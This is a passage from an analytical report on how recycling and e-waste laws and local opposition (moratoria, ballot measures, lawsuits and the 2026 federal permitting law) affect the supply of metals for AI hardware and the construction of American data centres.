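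If recyclers recover 1% of the gallium in old electronics, this scrap can meet at most 1% of demand, even if demand stops growing. Manufacturing waste is a better source because it is cleaner and more concentrated. The USGS has estimated that about 30% of the germanium used worldwide comes from recycled material, much of it scrap from making lenses and other optical parts.

The table also seems to suggest that long-lasting hardware makes a shortage worse, since it leaves less scrap. But a server that stays in use doesn't need a replacement. To keep a fleet growing by a factor $g$, a company has to buy this fraction of the fleet each year:

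$$\frac{1 - 1/g}{1 - 1/g^L}$$

Extending hardware life from three years to six cuts purchases by 46% if the fleet grows by 5% a year, but by only 11% if the fleet doubles every year, because nearly all purchases are then for expansion. Neither reuse nor recycling can therefore replace much mining while AI computing grows this fast, though both could replace far more if growth slowed.

The ceiling applies only to metal from AI companies' own hardware. They can also buy metal recycled from old cars, buildings and phones. Recyclers already produce about 4 million tonnes of copper a year from discarded products, almost four times what S&P Global estimates data centres used in 2025. If AI companies bought more of that copper, other users would need more from mines unless recyclers also recovered more.

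The largest opportunity for recycling is in e-waste from outside AI. Collecting and recycling one more percentage point of the world's e-waste in 2030 would add about 820,000 tonnes, nearly four times de Vries-Gao's highest estimate of the e-waste from all AI servers that year.

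## Recycling and waste laws and their effect on industry

Governments have been trying to get more of the world's e-waste recycled since the early 2000s. Their laws could affect AI computing in several ways:

- Companies may have to pay more to dispose of old equipment.
- Trade rules can stop owners from selling used equipment or scrap abroad.
- Design rules can force manufacturers to change their products.
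- Recycling targets can increase the supply of metal, if recyclers recover the metals that are scarce.

| Law | Applies from | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on hazardous substances (RoHS) | July 2006 | At most 0.1% lead in each material in a product, with exemptions |
| Japan's small-electronics law | April 2013 | Cities and approved recyclers collect old devices |
| EU e-waste directive (WEEE) | 2012, with the current target from 2019 | Countries collect 65% of the average weight sold in the previous three years, or 85% of the e-waste generated |
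| EU design rules for servers | March 2020 | Efficient power supplies and removable parts |
| EU Critical Raw Materials Act | May 2024 | Non-binding aim of 25% recycled material by 2030 |
| Basel Convention's e-waste rules | January 2025 | The importing country must agree to each shipment |

### Europe's missed collection targets

The e-waste directive makes producers pay for dealing with their products once people throw them away. Most producers pay fees to an organisation that does this for them. In theory, the fees also encourage better design, but *Extended producer responsibility* (EPRS, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, points out that this depends on how high the fees are and how much they vary between products. *Rewiring Producer Responsibility for E-Waste* (Hauschke, 2026), a policy brief for an environmental campaign group, argues that most schemes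 only pay for collection and recycling and do little to prevent waste.

The EU as a whole has never come close to its collection target. The collection rate rose from 38.6% in 2014 to 48.6% in 2019, then fell to 40.6% in 2022, according to the European Environment Agency's *Waste electrical and electronic equipment WEEE collection rate indicator*. Interreg Central Europe's *EU Commission Evaluates WEEE Directive* (2025) reports that only Bulgaria, Latvia and Slovakia met the target. In 2024, EU countries collected 12.3 kilograms of e-waste per person, while companies sold 32.4 kilograms of new equipment per person, according to EUbusiness' *12.3 kg of e-waste per person collected in EU* (2026).

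Part of the problem is the target itself. Suppose sales grow by a factor $g$ each year and every product lasts $L$ years. This year's waste is then whatever companies sold $L$ years ago, but the target depends on average sales over the previous three years, which are close to sales two years ago. A country that wants to meet the target has to collect this share of its waste:

$$0.65 \times g^{L-2}$$

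EU sales of electrical and electronic equipment per person grew by about 6.7% a year between 2015 and 2024. At that rate, a country has to collect 84% of its e-waste to meet the EU collection target if products last six years, and an impossible 109% if they last ten. WEEE Forum's *Towards more meaningful and robust WEEE management targets* (2025) also concludes that the target is unachievable. The WEEE Forum represents organisations that collect e-waste for producers, so its members would benefit from an easier target, but the arithmetic supports its conclusion. Sales per person have barely changed since 2022, so the target should gradually become easier to meet.

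The EU would also have missed the other target, which was to collect 85% of the e-waste generated. In 2021, its members collected 58%, or 4.9 million of 8.4 million tonnes, based on figures from the recyclers' association EuRIC (2025). Collection grew by 68% between 2012 and 2021, but EuRIC attributes this mainly to higher sales, so the growth is weak evidence that the directive worked.

These totals are also a poor guide to data centres, because household appliances and solar panels make up much of the weight. Disposal costs are probably trivial for an AI company. Suppose it had to pay $10 a kilogram, an invented and deliberately high figure, to get rid of a 130-kilogram server with eight accelerators. That would cost $1,300, less than 0.5% of the price of the accelerators at $35,000 each.

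### What lead-free solder cost chipmakers

The lead ban had a much clearer effect on how companies make chips. Manufacturers had used tin-lead solder to attach chips to circuit boards. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Accelerated switchover to lead-free solder in response to Europe's RoHS directive*, the replacement solder melts at about 30 degrees higher, so chip packages had to withstand more heat during assembly. Manufacturers had to find new package materials and check that the new joints were reliable.

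*Are you ready for lead-free electronics?*, a guide to the switch away from lead, cites an estimate that Intel had spent over $100 million removing lead from its chips. That is about 0.3% of Intel's 2005 sales of $39 billion, and the company probably spread the spending over several years.

The guide puts the whole electronics industry's cost of implementing the ban in the EU at $20 billion. A later survey put the cost at $32 billion, or 1.1% of the industry's revenue, according to Evertiq's *RoHS accounts for $32 billion* (2008). The average company spent $2.64 million to comply and another $482,000 a year to stay compliant. An American trade group, the Consumer Electronics Association, commissioned the survey, and its members had an interest in showing that regulation was expensive. The figures also include some spending that would have happened without the ban, since Japanese manufacturers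 had already begun phasing out lead.

The European ban on lead in electronics also affected companies that it did not legally cover. The University of Maryland's *Economic Ramifications of Lead-Free Electronics* notes that even exempt manufacturers had to switch to lead-free parts, because suppliers were phasing out parts with tin-lead finishes. A European rule can therefore change hardware that factories in Asia make for American data centres.

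Exemptions gave companies more time where lead was hard to replace. 3D InCites, a trade publication on chip packaging, reported in 2022 that the industry still had not finished removing lead after twenty years. One exemption covers solder with at least 85% lead. Manufacturers use this solder in power modules, which control large electric currents. The exemption expires on 31 December 2027 unless the EU extends it, according to EE Power's *Beyond Compliance*.

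World chip sales reached a record in 2006, the year the ban began. The ban may have delayed individual products, but any loss of output was too small to stop the industry from growing.

### Design rules for servers

*Commission Regulation (EU) 2019/424* sets design rules for servers sold in the EU. Manufacturers must make processors, memory, drives and graphics cards removable for repair or reuse, and provide a way to erase data securely. Both requirements could help operators resell old AI hardware instead of scrapping it.

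The rules exempt large servers and those with more than four processor sockets, according to *Servers and data storage products*, a summary from GZS, Slovenia's chamber of commerce. Nvidia's eight-GPU H100 server has only two ordinary processors, so the socket exemption does not apply to it. But servers with built-in accelerators are exempt from the regulation's limits on idle power use.

It is hard to tell whether the rules have changed anything. The European Commission's *Servers and data storage products* relies on modelled estimates of their impact rather than a comparison of servers before and after 2020. The Commission was supposed to review the rules by 2022, and its website still lists them as under review. The consultancy Compliance & Risks reports that the Commission has circulated a draft replacement that would make servers easier to take apart and require manufacturers to provide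 information about critical raw materials. The draft would also ban parts pairing, in which software prevents a machine from accepting a replacement part.

### The EU's 25% recycling aim

The EU's Critical Raw Materials Act aims for recycling to supply 25% of the EU's consumption of strategic materials by 2030. It covers 17 such materials, including copper, gallium, germanium and the rare earths in magnets. The European Court of Auditors' *Critical raw materials for the energy transition* (2026) examined progress towards this aim and looked at 26 materials that the energy transition needs, many of which AI hardware also contains. Recycled material from old products supplied 55% of the EU's copper but only 1–5% of its germanium and rare earths. Ten of the 26 materials, including gallium and silicon metal, were not recycled. These figures come from a 2023 study that predates the Act, so they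 cannot be used to judge its effect.

The auditors also found that the EU has no method for deciding how much each material counts towards the 25%. Suppose companies use 1,000 tonnes of copper, 55% recycled, and one tonne of gallium, none recycled. If the EU adds up the weights, recycled material makes up about 55% of the total. The EU would far exceed its 25% aim, even though chipmakers would have no recycled gallium.

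The e-waste directive's recycling targets are also based mainly on weight, so they give recyclers no reason to recover small amounts of metal that are hard to extract. Precious metals make up only about 0.01% of e-waste by weight, according to EuRIC, so recovering them adds almost nothing to the total weight recycled.

The Act is also behind schedule. By May 2025, the Commission was supposed to list the products and waste from which recyclers could recover the most critical material. It had not published the list by November 2025, and member states have two years after publication to draw up their recycling plans. Many plans may therefore arrive only about two years before the 2030 deadline.

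Recyclers told the auditors that high processing costs and a lack of material make it hard to compete. About 90% of waste stays in the EU country that generated it, partly because of cross-border paperwork, so many plants cannot get enough waste to become profitable. The Commission responded that the EU could still make meaningful progress towards its 2030 aims, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe is 'dangerously dependent' on third countries for raw materials, warn auditors*.

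### Exports of used equipment and scrap

Until 2025, exporters could ship some non-hazardous e-waste with few controls. The Basel Convention, a treaty on the waste trade, now requires the importing country's consent for all e-waste shipments. The rules apply to waste, so a company can still export a working accelerator for reuse, although it may have to prove to customs officials that it works.

American companies face tighter limits because the United States has not joined the convention. Members generally cannot trade the waste it covers with non-members without a separate agreement. Resource Recycling reports that the United States may no longer be able to export circuit boards to Southeast Asia. It can still send them to smelters in countries that belong to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), such as Japan and Belgium, if those countries consent. Boards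 that once went to cruder plants may now go to these smelters, so the rules could increase the amount of metal recovered.

The Recycled Materials Association's *Basel Convention E-Amendments Set to Enter into Force on January 1, 2025* predicted disruption that might last weeks or months. The association represents American recyclers, many of which export scrap, and its prediction doesn't measure how much trade actually fell. Even a long disruption would mainly affect recyclers and the owners of old equipment, since a company can install new accelerators without first exporting its retired boards.

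The EU also wants to keep more of its scrap. Recycling Europe's *The Recyclers Bulletin* reports that in November 2025 the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said the Commission was preparing a measure, short of a complete export ban, to keep enough aluminium scrap in Europe. Eco-Business' *EU scrap rules threaten aluminium supply to Southeast Asian recyclers* warns that Thailand and Malaysia could lose direct access to European metal waste.

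Limits on scrap exports move scrap from one group of recyclers to another without creating more metal. European smelters would pay less for scrap and Asian ones would pay more. If the European price fell far enough, people would have less reason to collect scrap. AI companies would gain little, since most of their hardware comes from Asia.

The Commission had planned to publish a broader proposal, the Circular Economy Act, in the third quarter of 2026, according to EPRS, but The European Files' *A Circular Economy Act that delivers for European consumers* (2026) still described it as upcoming on 4 December. In June, the Commission was considering mandatory recovery targets for particular materials and minimum recycled content, according to ERP's *Circular Economy Act* (2026). *Leaked EU plans set out EPR reforms and scrap export controls* reports that a leaked draft also includes possible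 limits on scrap exports.

The European Commission has been cutting back on environmental rules. ERP's *Green Deal* (2025) reports that the Commission stopped work on about 60 planned follow-up measures, including some on e-waste and hazardous substances. Companies therefore cannot assume that every rule the EU announces will take effect.

### Japan's small-electronics law

Japan has also struggled to collect enough discarded devices. Under its 2013 law, approved recyclers can collect devices across several regions without a separate waste permit from each local government, which avoids some of the paperwork that European recyclers complain about. The government aimed to collect 140,000 tonnes a year by fiscal 2015, but the total that year was about 67,000 tonnes, and by 2020 it had reached only about 100,000.

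The Tokyo Olympics gave people another reason to hand in their devices. Between 2017 and 2019, organisers collected about 79,000 tonnes of small electronics and 6.2 million phones and recovered metal from them for the medals, including 32 kilograms of gold. That is less than a third of the gold in the A100 cards that would fill a one-gigawatt data centre. The law covers the kinds of device that households use, so its results don't show how Japanese companies dispose of servers.

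### Do waste laws slow the industry?

None of these surveys and evaluations isolates a law's effect on chip output or data-centre construction. To measure that effect, researchers would need to compare companies covered by a law with similar companies that were not, before and after it took effect. Even the lead ban would be hard to study this way, because exempt companies changed their products too.

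The figures suggest that the costs are small for large companies. Intel spent $100 million on removing lead. Even after allowing for inflation, that is about what a week's wait for power would cost the owners of a site like the Abilene campus. The average cost of $2.64 million would matter more to a small supplier with $20 million in sales. If such a company were the only source of a chemical or part, its difficulties could delay much larger manufacturers, though there is no sign that this happened with lead.

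A future ban could be more disruptive than the EU's lead ban if it covered a material with no good substitute and allowed no exemptions. The lead ban's record is reassuring mainly because the EU gave companies years to prepare and let them keep using lead where they could not replace it.

### Does recycling policy secure supply?

Recycling policy is most likely to help with copper, because recyclers already know how to recover it and can sell it easily. The EU failed to collect about 3.5 million tonnes of e-waste in 2021. Collecting more of it would increase the supply of copper and precious metals for all manufacturers, including those that make AI hardware.

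Secure supplies of gallium and germanium are much less likely. If China stopped granting export licences, a European source would be more useful for these metals than for any others, and even a few tonnes could keep some factories running. But the current targets reward recyclers for handling large weights of material, and the fast growth in AI hardware further limits the share of its demand for these metals that old equipment can meet.

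The auditors recommend that the Commission consider binding targets for individual materials where recycling is technically feasible. The EU has already set such targets for cobalt, copper, lithium and nickel in batteries, with deadlines between 2026 and 2032, so it is too early to judge the results. For other materials, the auditors gave the Commission until 2029 to act on their recommendation. Such targets are unlikely to bring chipmakers much extra gallium before the 2030s unless the Circular Economy Act introduces them sooner.

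## How local opposition stops or delays data centres

A town council can stop a data centre from opening, whereas waste laws add a little to its cost. Most American projects need local approval for their use of land and often for their water supply. Over the past year, hundreds of towns, cities and counties have used that power to pause or ban new data centres.

### The approvals a project needs

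A developer usually starts by buying land, or an option to buy it later at an agreed price, and often tries to keep the plan quiet. *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026) summarises a guide from Cuyahoga County, Ohio, to recognising a data-centre application. The signs include large parcels of land, limited liability companies and vague descriptions such as "technology park". Some developers also ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, which some states have restricted, according to *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026).

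The developer then needs a series of decisions, which vary by state and site:

| Decision | Who usually makes it | How residents can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Rezoning or a special permit | Planning board, then the council or county commissioners | Hearings, petitions, lawsuits and, in some states, referendums |
| Water and sewer service | City or local utility | Public meetings, pressure on the council |
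| Electricity supply | Utility, sometimes with the state regulator's approval | Comments, or joining the regulator's case |
| Air permit for generators or turbines | State or local environmental agency | Comments and appeals |
| Tax breaks | State legislature, county or city | Lobbying and elections |

Rezoning gives opponents their best chance, because elected officials vote on it in public and can often refuse. If the existing zoning allows data centres, there may be no vote, and planning staff only check that the design follows the rules. A moratorium blocks approval without a vote by freezing applications while officials write new rules.

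After a local government approves a data centre, residents can still sue, usually over procedure. In August 2025, a Virginia judge voided the rezoning of about 2,100 acres in Prince William County for a data-centre complex because the county had not given proper notice of the hearing. The county board had approved the rezoning 20 months earlier. The ruling put the whole project in doubt, and the developers appealed.

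States also make most of the decisions about electricity. They oversee retail supply, local distribution and the siting of power plants, while federal regulators oversee transmission and wholesale sales, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Latitude Media reports that in June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission declined to take control of large users' grid connections away from the states. The National Association of Counties says counties help decide where power lines and large customers' facilities go. A developer with one county's support may therefore still need a power line through another county.

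### The dispute in Charlotte

Opponents can win a moratorium after construction has begun, as they did in Charlotte, North Carolina's largest city. Thomae (2026), in *Data center moratorium fever for NC local governments*, describes a campaign against two projects in the east of the city. American Tower, a Boston company, was already building one of them.

The local branch of the Party for Socialism and Liberation went door to door near the American Tower site. One of its organisers, Dana Alhasan, said many residents had not heard of the project, or knew of it only from a neighbour or the party's petition. The branch then held press conferences and demonstrations with other community groups. On 8 June 2026, the city council voted unanimously for a 150-day moratorium on new data centres. The city said it would use the time to study infrastructure capacity, noise and other environmental concerns.

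Alhasan credits the campaign for the council's moratorium. The campaign probably helped, but dozens of other local governments in North Carolina had passed moratoria in the previous six months, so the council might have acted anyway. A moratorium on new development also doesn't normally stop a project that already has its permits, so the campaign may have done more to change the rules for later developers than to stop the project that prompted it.

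Opponents can have more effect before construction starts. In Socorro County, New Mexico, a foreign company withdrew its proposal and the county commissioners then approved a one-year moratorium, according to the Office of Rep. Gabe Vasquez. The office attributes the withdrawal to the congressman's public opposition, but that claim is hard to check.

### Why people object

Gallup found in March 2026 that 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centres in their local area, and 48% strongly opposed it. *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy* (Hunter, 2026) reports that these opponents most often mentioned heavy use of water, energy and other resources, followed by quality of life, higher utility bills and pollution, particularly noise.

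Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) reports that 71% of respondents to the news outlet's October poll opposed a data centre near their homes, up from 42% a year earlier. This matches the other poll's 71% partly by coincidence, since the questions differ. The increase is more informative because both figures come from the same pollster. Neither poll measures support for a national ban, since someone can oppose a data centre nearby and accept one elsewhere.

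Some people also dislike AI itself. Gallup asked specifically about AI data centres, so its result may partly reflect opinions of the technology, but the reasons people give don't show how much. Dislike of AI probably matters less to councils, because a planning board can more easily justify a refusal by citing noise or water than by citing a view about AI.

Opponents also object to tax breaks. Texas's sales-tax exemption for data centres is projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). A community organiser in El Paso told Ruddock that rural voters resented the money because officials were closing their schools for lack of funds. Supporters reply that data centres bring jobs, investment and tax revenue. President Trump wrote in August that communities opposing them would "end up being backwards and poor".

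### Do data centres raise household bills?

The office of Rep. Josh Riley, a New York Democrat, makes the usual complaint that data centres need expensive grid upgrades and that utilities can pass the cost on to families and small businesses. But a data centre also buys a lot of electricity, which spreads the cost of existing power lines and plants over more sales.

Suppose a utility has annual costs $C$ and sells a quantity $Q$ of electricity, so the average price is $C/Q$. A data centre adds $\Delta C$ to the costs and $\Delta Q$ to the sales. The average price falls if

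$$\frac{\Delta C}{\Delta Q} < \frac{C}{Q}$$

and rises if the new electricity costs more per unit than the old. As an invented example, take a utility that spends $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, at an average of 10 cents each. A data centre buys another 2 billion. If supplying it costs $150 million, the average falls to 9.6 cents. If the utility has to build new plants and lines and the cost is $300 million, the average rises to 10.8 cents. Other customers avoid that increase only if the data centre pays the full $300 million itself.

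There is evidence that growing demand for electricity can either raise or lower prices. A 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that average electricity prices in American states, after inflation, had generally fallen between 2019 and 2024 where demand grew most, and risen where it shrank. This is good evidence that growth doesn't always raise prices. However, cheap electricity also attracts large users, so low prices may have caused some of the growth in demand, and many grids had more spare capacity in those years than they do now.

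The evidence for higher bills is strongest where spare capacity has run out. PJM's independent market monitor recalculated the grid operator's 2025–26 auction without existing and expected data centres. It concluded that data centres accounted for $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion that power plants would receive for being available. These payments are only part of the wholesale price of electricity, so data centres caused a smaller share of the region's price rise in early 2026, at most a quarter.

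Virginia has more data centres than any other state. In 2024, its legislature's audit commission found that they were paying their full share of electricity costs under the rates at the time, but that further growth would probably raise costs for everyone. By 2040, a typical household served by Dominion, the state's largest utility, could pay an extra $14 to $37 a month, before inflation. The commission has no obvious stake in the answer, but a forecast that far ahead depends heavily on how many data centres developers build.

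The opponents' claim is therefore well supported for PJM's region and weaker as a rule for the whole country. But a local moratorium is a poor way to protect a town's households from higher bills, because PJM's auction sets prices across a large region. If the developer builds in another PJM county instead, households in the first town can still pay more, although they avoid the project's noise and local water use.

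### How the moratoria spread

Maine came close to a statewide ban, but New York was the first state to impose a moratorium. Governor Kathy Hochul's order of 14 July 2026 pauses permits for up to a year for data centres that draw 50 megawatts or more, while officials write rules on electricity costs, the grid and the environment. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that other governors have hesitated to follow. Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause in grid connections rather than construction, and an audit of the projects.

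Cities and counties moved faster than the states. A research lab at the University of Virginia reviewed 73 local moratoria passed in June, 66 in July and 57 in August, more than in the first five months of the year combined. It reviewed 28 from September. Adoption may have slowed because many of the most worried communities had already acted, or because opponents were preparing for the November ballot. Some of the drop could also come from a lag in the lab's records.

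Published totals differ widely. By early November, the lab had reviewed more than 300 local moratoria still in force, in 45 states. A month earlier, Scripps News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) had counted towns, cities and counties that had passed a moratorium or a ban. The Scripps count includes permanent bans and, apparently, pauses that have ended. The lab's total excludes both, as well as any moratorium its researchers had not reviewed.

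The monthly figures for June to August add up to 196, so January to May account for at most 195. Including September's 28, the lab had reviewed between 224 and 419 moratoria passed in the first nine months of 2026. Expired pauses, permanent bans and missing records could plausibly make up the rest of Scripps's total, so the two counts don't contradict each other.

Even if 500 places restricted data centres, they would make up about 1.3% of the roughly 38,700 counties, cities, towns and townships in the United States. Opponents organise where developers are looking for land, so these places are not a random sample, but many had no project to stop. Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in neighbouring Hermantown, Minnesota. Harpersville, Alabama, passed a six-month moratorium after developers approached nearby towns. When one town restricts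 data centres, others may expect the rejected projects to come to them and adopt their own restrictions.

Some of these places could still receive proposals. Developers have proposed 32.2 GW of data centres in Pennsylvania, which has 1.5 GW in operation, according to *Map shows where permitting bill could spur new data centers* (Gibbs, 2026). A council that has never handled such an application may reasonably want its rules in place before the first one arrives.

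Most moratoria are temporary. Among 126 in the Virginia lab's database, the most common length is one year, but local governments have extended at least 25 of them. Several in California began as 45-day emergency measures and were later extended by months or years. Independence County, Arkansas, paused data centres for much longer, through 2031, because of its limited water supply.

A one-year pause may not delay a project by a full year, because the developer may be waiting that long for power anyway or may have another site ready. But Aton points out that different rules in each place add time and expense, and that lobbying hundreds of local governments is harder than lobbying a few states.

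### The November 2026 ballots

On 3 November, voters approved 33 of 34 local measures to restrict data centres. They also rejected all 13 measures that favoured development, some of which only advised officials to support a project. Those 13 won an average of 20.2% of the vote, counting each place equally. These figures come from Ballotpedia's end-of-November list, which Hunter cites. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes an earlier count of 41 measures, all restrictive, so the two counts are not directly comparable.

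Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, links the results to worries about electricity costs, local control and the speed of AI construction. The measures differed a great deal in severity:

- Voters in Perry, Ohio, required financial guarantees from developers that receive tax incentives.
- In Janesville, Wisconsin, projects costing more than $450 million at a former car factory site now need voters' approval.
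- El Dorado and Americus, both in Kansas, banned large data centres along with some battery storage.

The near-unanimous results probably overstate national opposition, because most of these measures reached the ballot where opponents were already organised. But the margins were too large for a developer to dismiss as the work of a few activists. A developer can still build in Perry and Janesville by meeting the new conditions, but has to find another site where the Kansas bans apply.

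Elections for state office may matter more, since a governor or legislature can act across a whole state. In Texas, the incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, called during the campaign for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. The senator-elect, James Talarico, wants to end the sales-tax exemption. Their victories don't show that data centres decided the vote, since both candidates also ran on other issues, and Data Center Watch had found limited evidence in September that a candidate's position on data centres consistently affects results.

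### Payments, pledges and lawsuits

Developers can try to win approval with a community benefit agreement, a contract in which they promise money, jobs or limits on noise and water use. Jackson and Bernard list guides to these agreements from the Brookings Institution and the Federation of American Scientists, and a Columbia University database of existing agreements.

In September 2025, the board of Saline Township, Michigan, refused to rezone farmland for a data centre. Within days, the developer, Related Digital, and the landowners sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. The township settled the following month and let the project go ahead. In return, the developer promised about $14 million for fire services, farmland preservation and other local purposes.

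That was about 0.2% of the site's announced cost of $7 billion. Opening a site like the Abilene campus one day earlier would be worth $22 million, which is more than this amount, so developers have good reason to offer much more. Money is less likely to persuade residents whose main objection is noise or the loss of farmland.

Companies have also promised to pay for their own power under Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. The pledge is voluntary, but state regulators may use its commitments to judge the electricity contracts of developers that have not signed it, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq.

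A developer that sues over a moratorium will find it hard to argue that a short pause amounts to taking its property. In a 2002 case over land around Lake Tahoe, the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month building moratorium did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation, but suggested that courts should be more sceptical of pauses longer than a year. A one-year moratorium to write zoning rules is therefore fairly safe from such a claim, while the one in Independence County is more open to challenge. Developers may do better by arguing that a council lacked authority under state law or skipped a required hearing. Even a weak lawsuit can put pressure on a small township that cannot afford a long dispute.

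Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, opposes moratoria, arguing in E&E News' *Heinrich releases data center energy plan* that they push data centres to places with the lowest standards and the least ability to resist. The moratoria in Superior and Harpersville show that officials expect projects to spread to neighbouring towns, but they aren't evidence of where rejected projects actually go.

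### What the federal law changes

Heinrich helped write the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which Trump signed on 3 December 2026 (White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026). The law speeds up federal approval of power lines, pipelines and other infrastructure. It also directs FERC to make large data centres pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need, according to Edwards's *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (2026).

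It is not yet clear which data centres will have to pay. Associated Press' *Trump signs permitting reform bill targeting energy costs and project delays* (2026) describes a requirement for new AI data centres. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, who co-wrote the law, says it covers existing ones too, in ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026). FERC has 90 days to propose rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026).

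Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA*, estimate that data centres could pay $55 billion in transmission costs under the new rules. That is $35 billion more than under current policy, and Heinrich's office gives the period as ten years. If all the extra money went to lowering the bills of about 130 million American households, each would save

$$\frac{\$35 \text{ billion}}{10 \times 12 \times 130 \text{ million}} \approx \$2.24$$

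a month. Businesses would receive some of it, so the real saving would be smaller. The Virginia forecast of $14 to $37 is much higher partly because it covers power generation as well as transmission, in a state with an unusual number of data centres.

The transmission charges alone would not stop demand from raising prices in PJM's auction. Energy Secretary Chris Wright says developers must also provide new power and make sure nearby electricity prices don't rise. If FERC's rules require each data centre to add enough dependable generation to cover its own use, they could also prevent most of the increase in auction prices.

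States can adopt further protections for other customers. Evergreen Action, which campaigned for the bill, says in *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026) that the law also protects families from paying for grid upgrades if a data centre closes or never opens, and gives communities federal technical help in judging proposals. The Sierra Club, which campaigned against it, argued that it takes power away from communities and tribes. Critics also objected to its limits on court review, which could make it harder for residents to delay a project by suing over a federal permit for a power line or pipeline.

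By law, state and local governments make most decisions about the data centre itself. Hunter explains that data centres typically don't need federal permits, so faster federal approval does little for a developer whose application a county has frozen. This also limits the effect of Trump's July 2025 order for federal agencies to speed up reviews of data-centre projects that add more than 100 megawatts of demand.

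FERC's proposal is due by early March 2027, and many local moratoria expire between December 2026 and summer 2027. Stronger protection for household bills may persuade some councils to accept applications again. Councils that imposed moratoria because of water or noise will still have to write their own rules, extend the moratoria or turn them into bans.

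## How much computing capacity opposition has cost

Opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 American data-centre projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). That was the largest disruption Data Center Watch had recorded in any quarter. But developers would have spent the money over many years and may still build some of the projects, so the loss of computing is probably much smaller than the figure suggests.

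### Who counts the projects

The political risk analyst Miquel Vila maintains Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs (Fortune, 2026). It counts blocked and delayed projects together and values them by their planned investment. For the second quarter, it counted 45 projects worth $68 billion. *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026) describes this combined total as "blocked".

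Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, counted 16 data center projects that stopped because of community opposition in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier, according to *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026). Local governments formally refused seven of them and blocked four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports Relae's estimate that the projects were worth $64 billion.

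Heatmap Pro, the data service of Heatmap News, also tracks cancellations, using regulatory filings, local media and a survey of public officials. It counted at least $260 billion in canceled projects in the first nine months of 2026, including about $130 billion in the third quarter, twice Relae's figure. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) describes this as an undercount because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment.

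The latest quarterly figure, $64 billion, is not directly comparable with the earlier $130 billion and $68 billion because it comes from a different tracker and leaves out delays, so the decline may not mean that opposition is fading. Heatmap Pro used one method all year, and by its count developers cancelled about as much in the third quarter as in the first two combined.

A few very large projects can also account for most of a quarter's total. Data Center Watch valued the projects blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025 at $98 billion, well over half of its total for that year and more than in the same quarter of 2026. Even simple counts of cancellations vary by source. Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion* (2026) reports that Heatmap Pro found 25 in all of 2025, while The Guardian found 26 in December and January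 alone.

### From dollars to gigawatts

The 25 projects cancelled in 2025 would have needed at least 4.7 GW, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). The main totals for 2026 are in dollars, so converting them to gigawatts requires a cost per gigawatt. S&P Global's example of a training site costs $13 billion per gigawatt, probably excluding most of the accelerators. The Abilene campus, at $40 billion for 1.2 GW, costs about $33.3 billion per gigawatt. Only some developers include the computers in the value they announce, so the table uses both costs.

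| Tracker and period (2026) | What it counts | Announced value | At $13 billion per GW | At $33.3 billion per GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch, first quarter | Blocked or delayed | $130 billion | 10 GW | 3.9 GW |
| Data Center Watch, second quarter | Blocked or delayed | $68 billion | 5.2 GW | 2.0 GW |
| Relae, third quarter | Stopped | $64 billion | 4.9 GW | 1.9 GW |
| Heatmap Pro, first nine months | Cancelled | $260 billion | 20 GW | 7.8 GW |

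The average project cancelled in 2025 was about 188 megawatts. If Relae's 16 projects were the same size, they would total about 3 gigawatts, which is within the range in the table.

### Why the totals overstate the loss

A project that Data Center Watch counts as delayed may open a few months late or never. Fortune reports that more than 20 projects were cancelled in the first quarter of 2026, so perhaps 50 of the 75 projects were only delayed. A blocked project can also recover quickly. One in Saline Township, Michigan, was revived when the township settled with the developer a month after refusing the project. Fortune puts that project's cost at $16 billion, up from $7 billion.

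Delays are often the clearest public sign that a project is dead, according to Olivia Wang, an analyst at the research firm Sightline Climate (Hiar, 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). Counting only formal cancellations would therefore miss some of the lost capacity.

Many cancelled projects might never have opened even without opposition. Uptime Intelligence's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026) found that none of the projects opponents had stopped or endangered in early 2026 had involved any investment in physical infrastructure. Around Edwardsville, Illinois, opposition stalled several possible data centres before the developer had applied to build one. In Texas, companies had asked to connect more than 410 GW of large users to the grid by April 2026. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter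 Capacity Is Canceled*, regard 311 GW of that as phantom demand from data centres.

Announced sizes also cover many years of construction. A Texas project called Data City was supposed to reach 5 GW, but its developer planned only 0.3 GW for 2026. If the developer cancelled it, the loss for that year would be at most 6% of the announced size.

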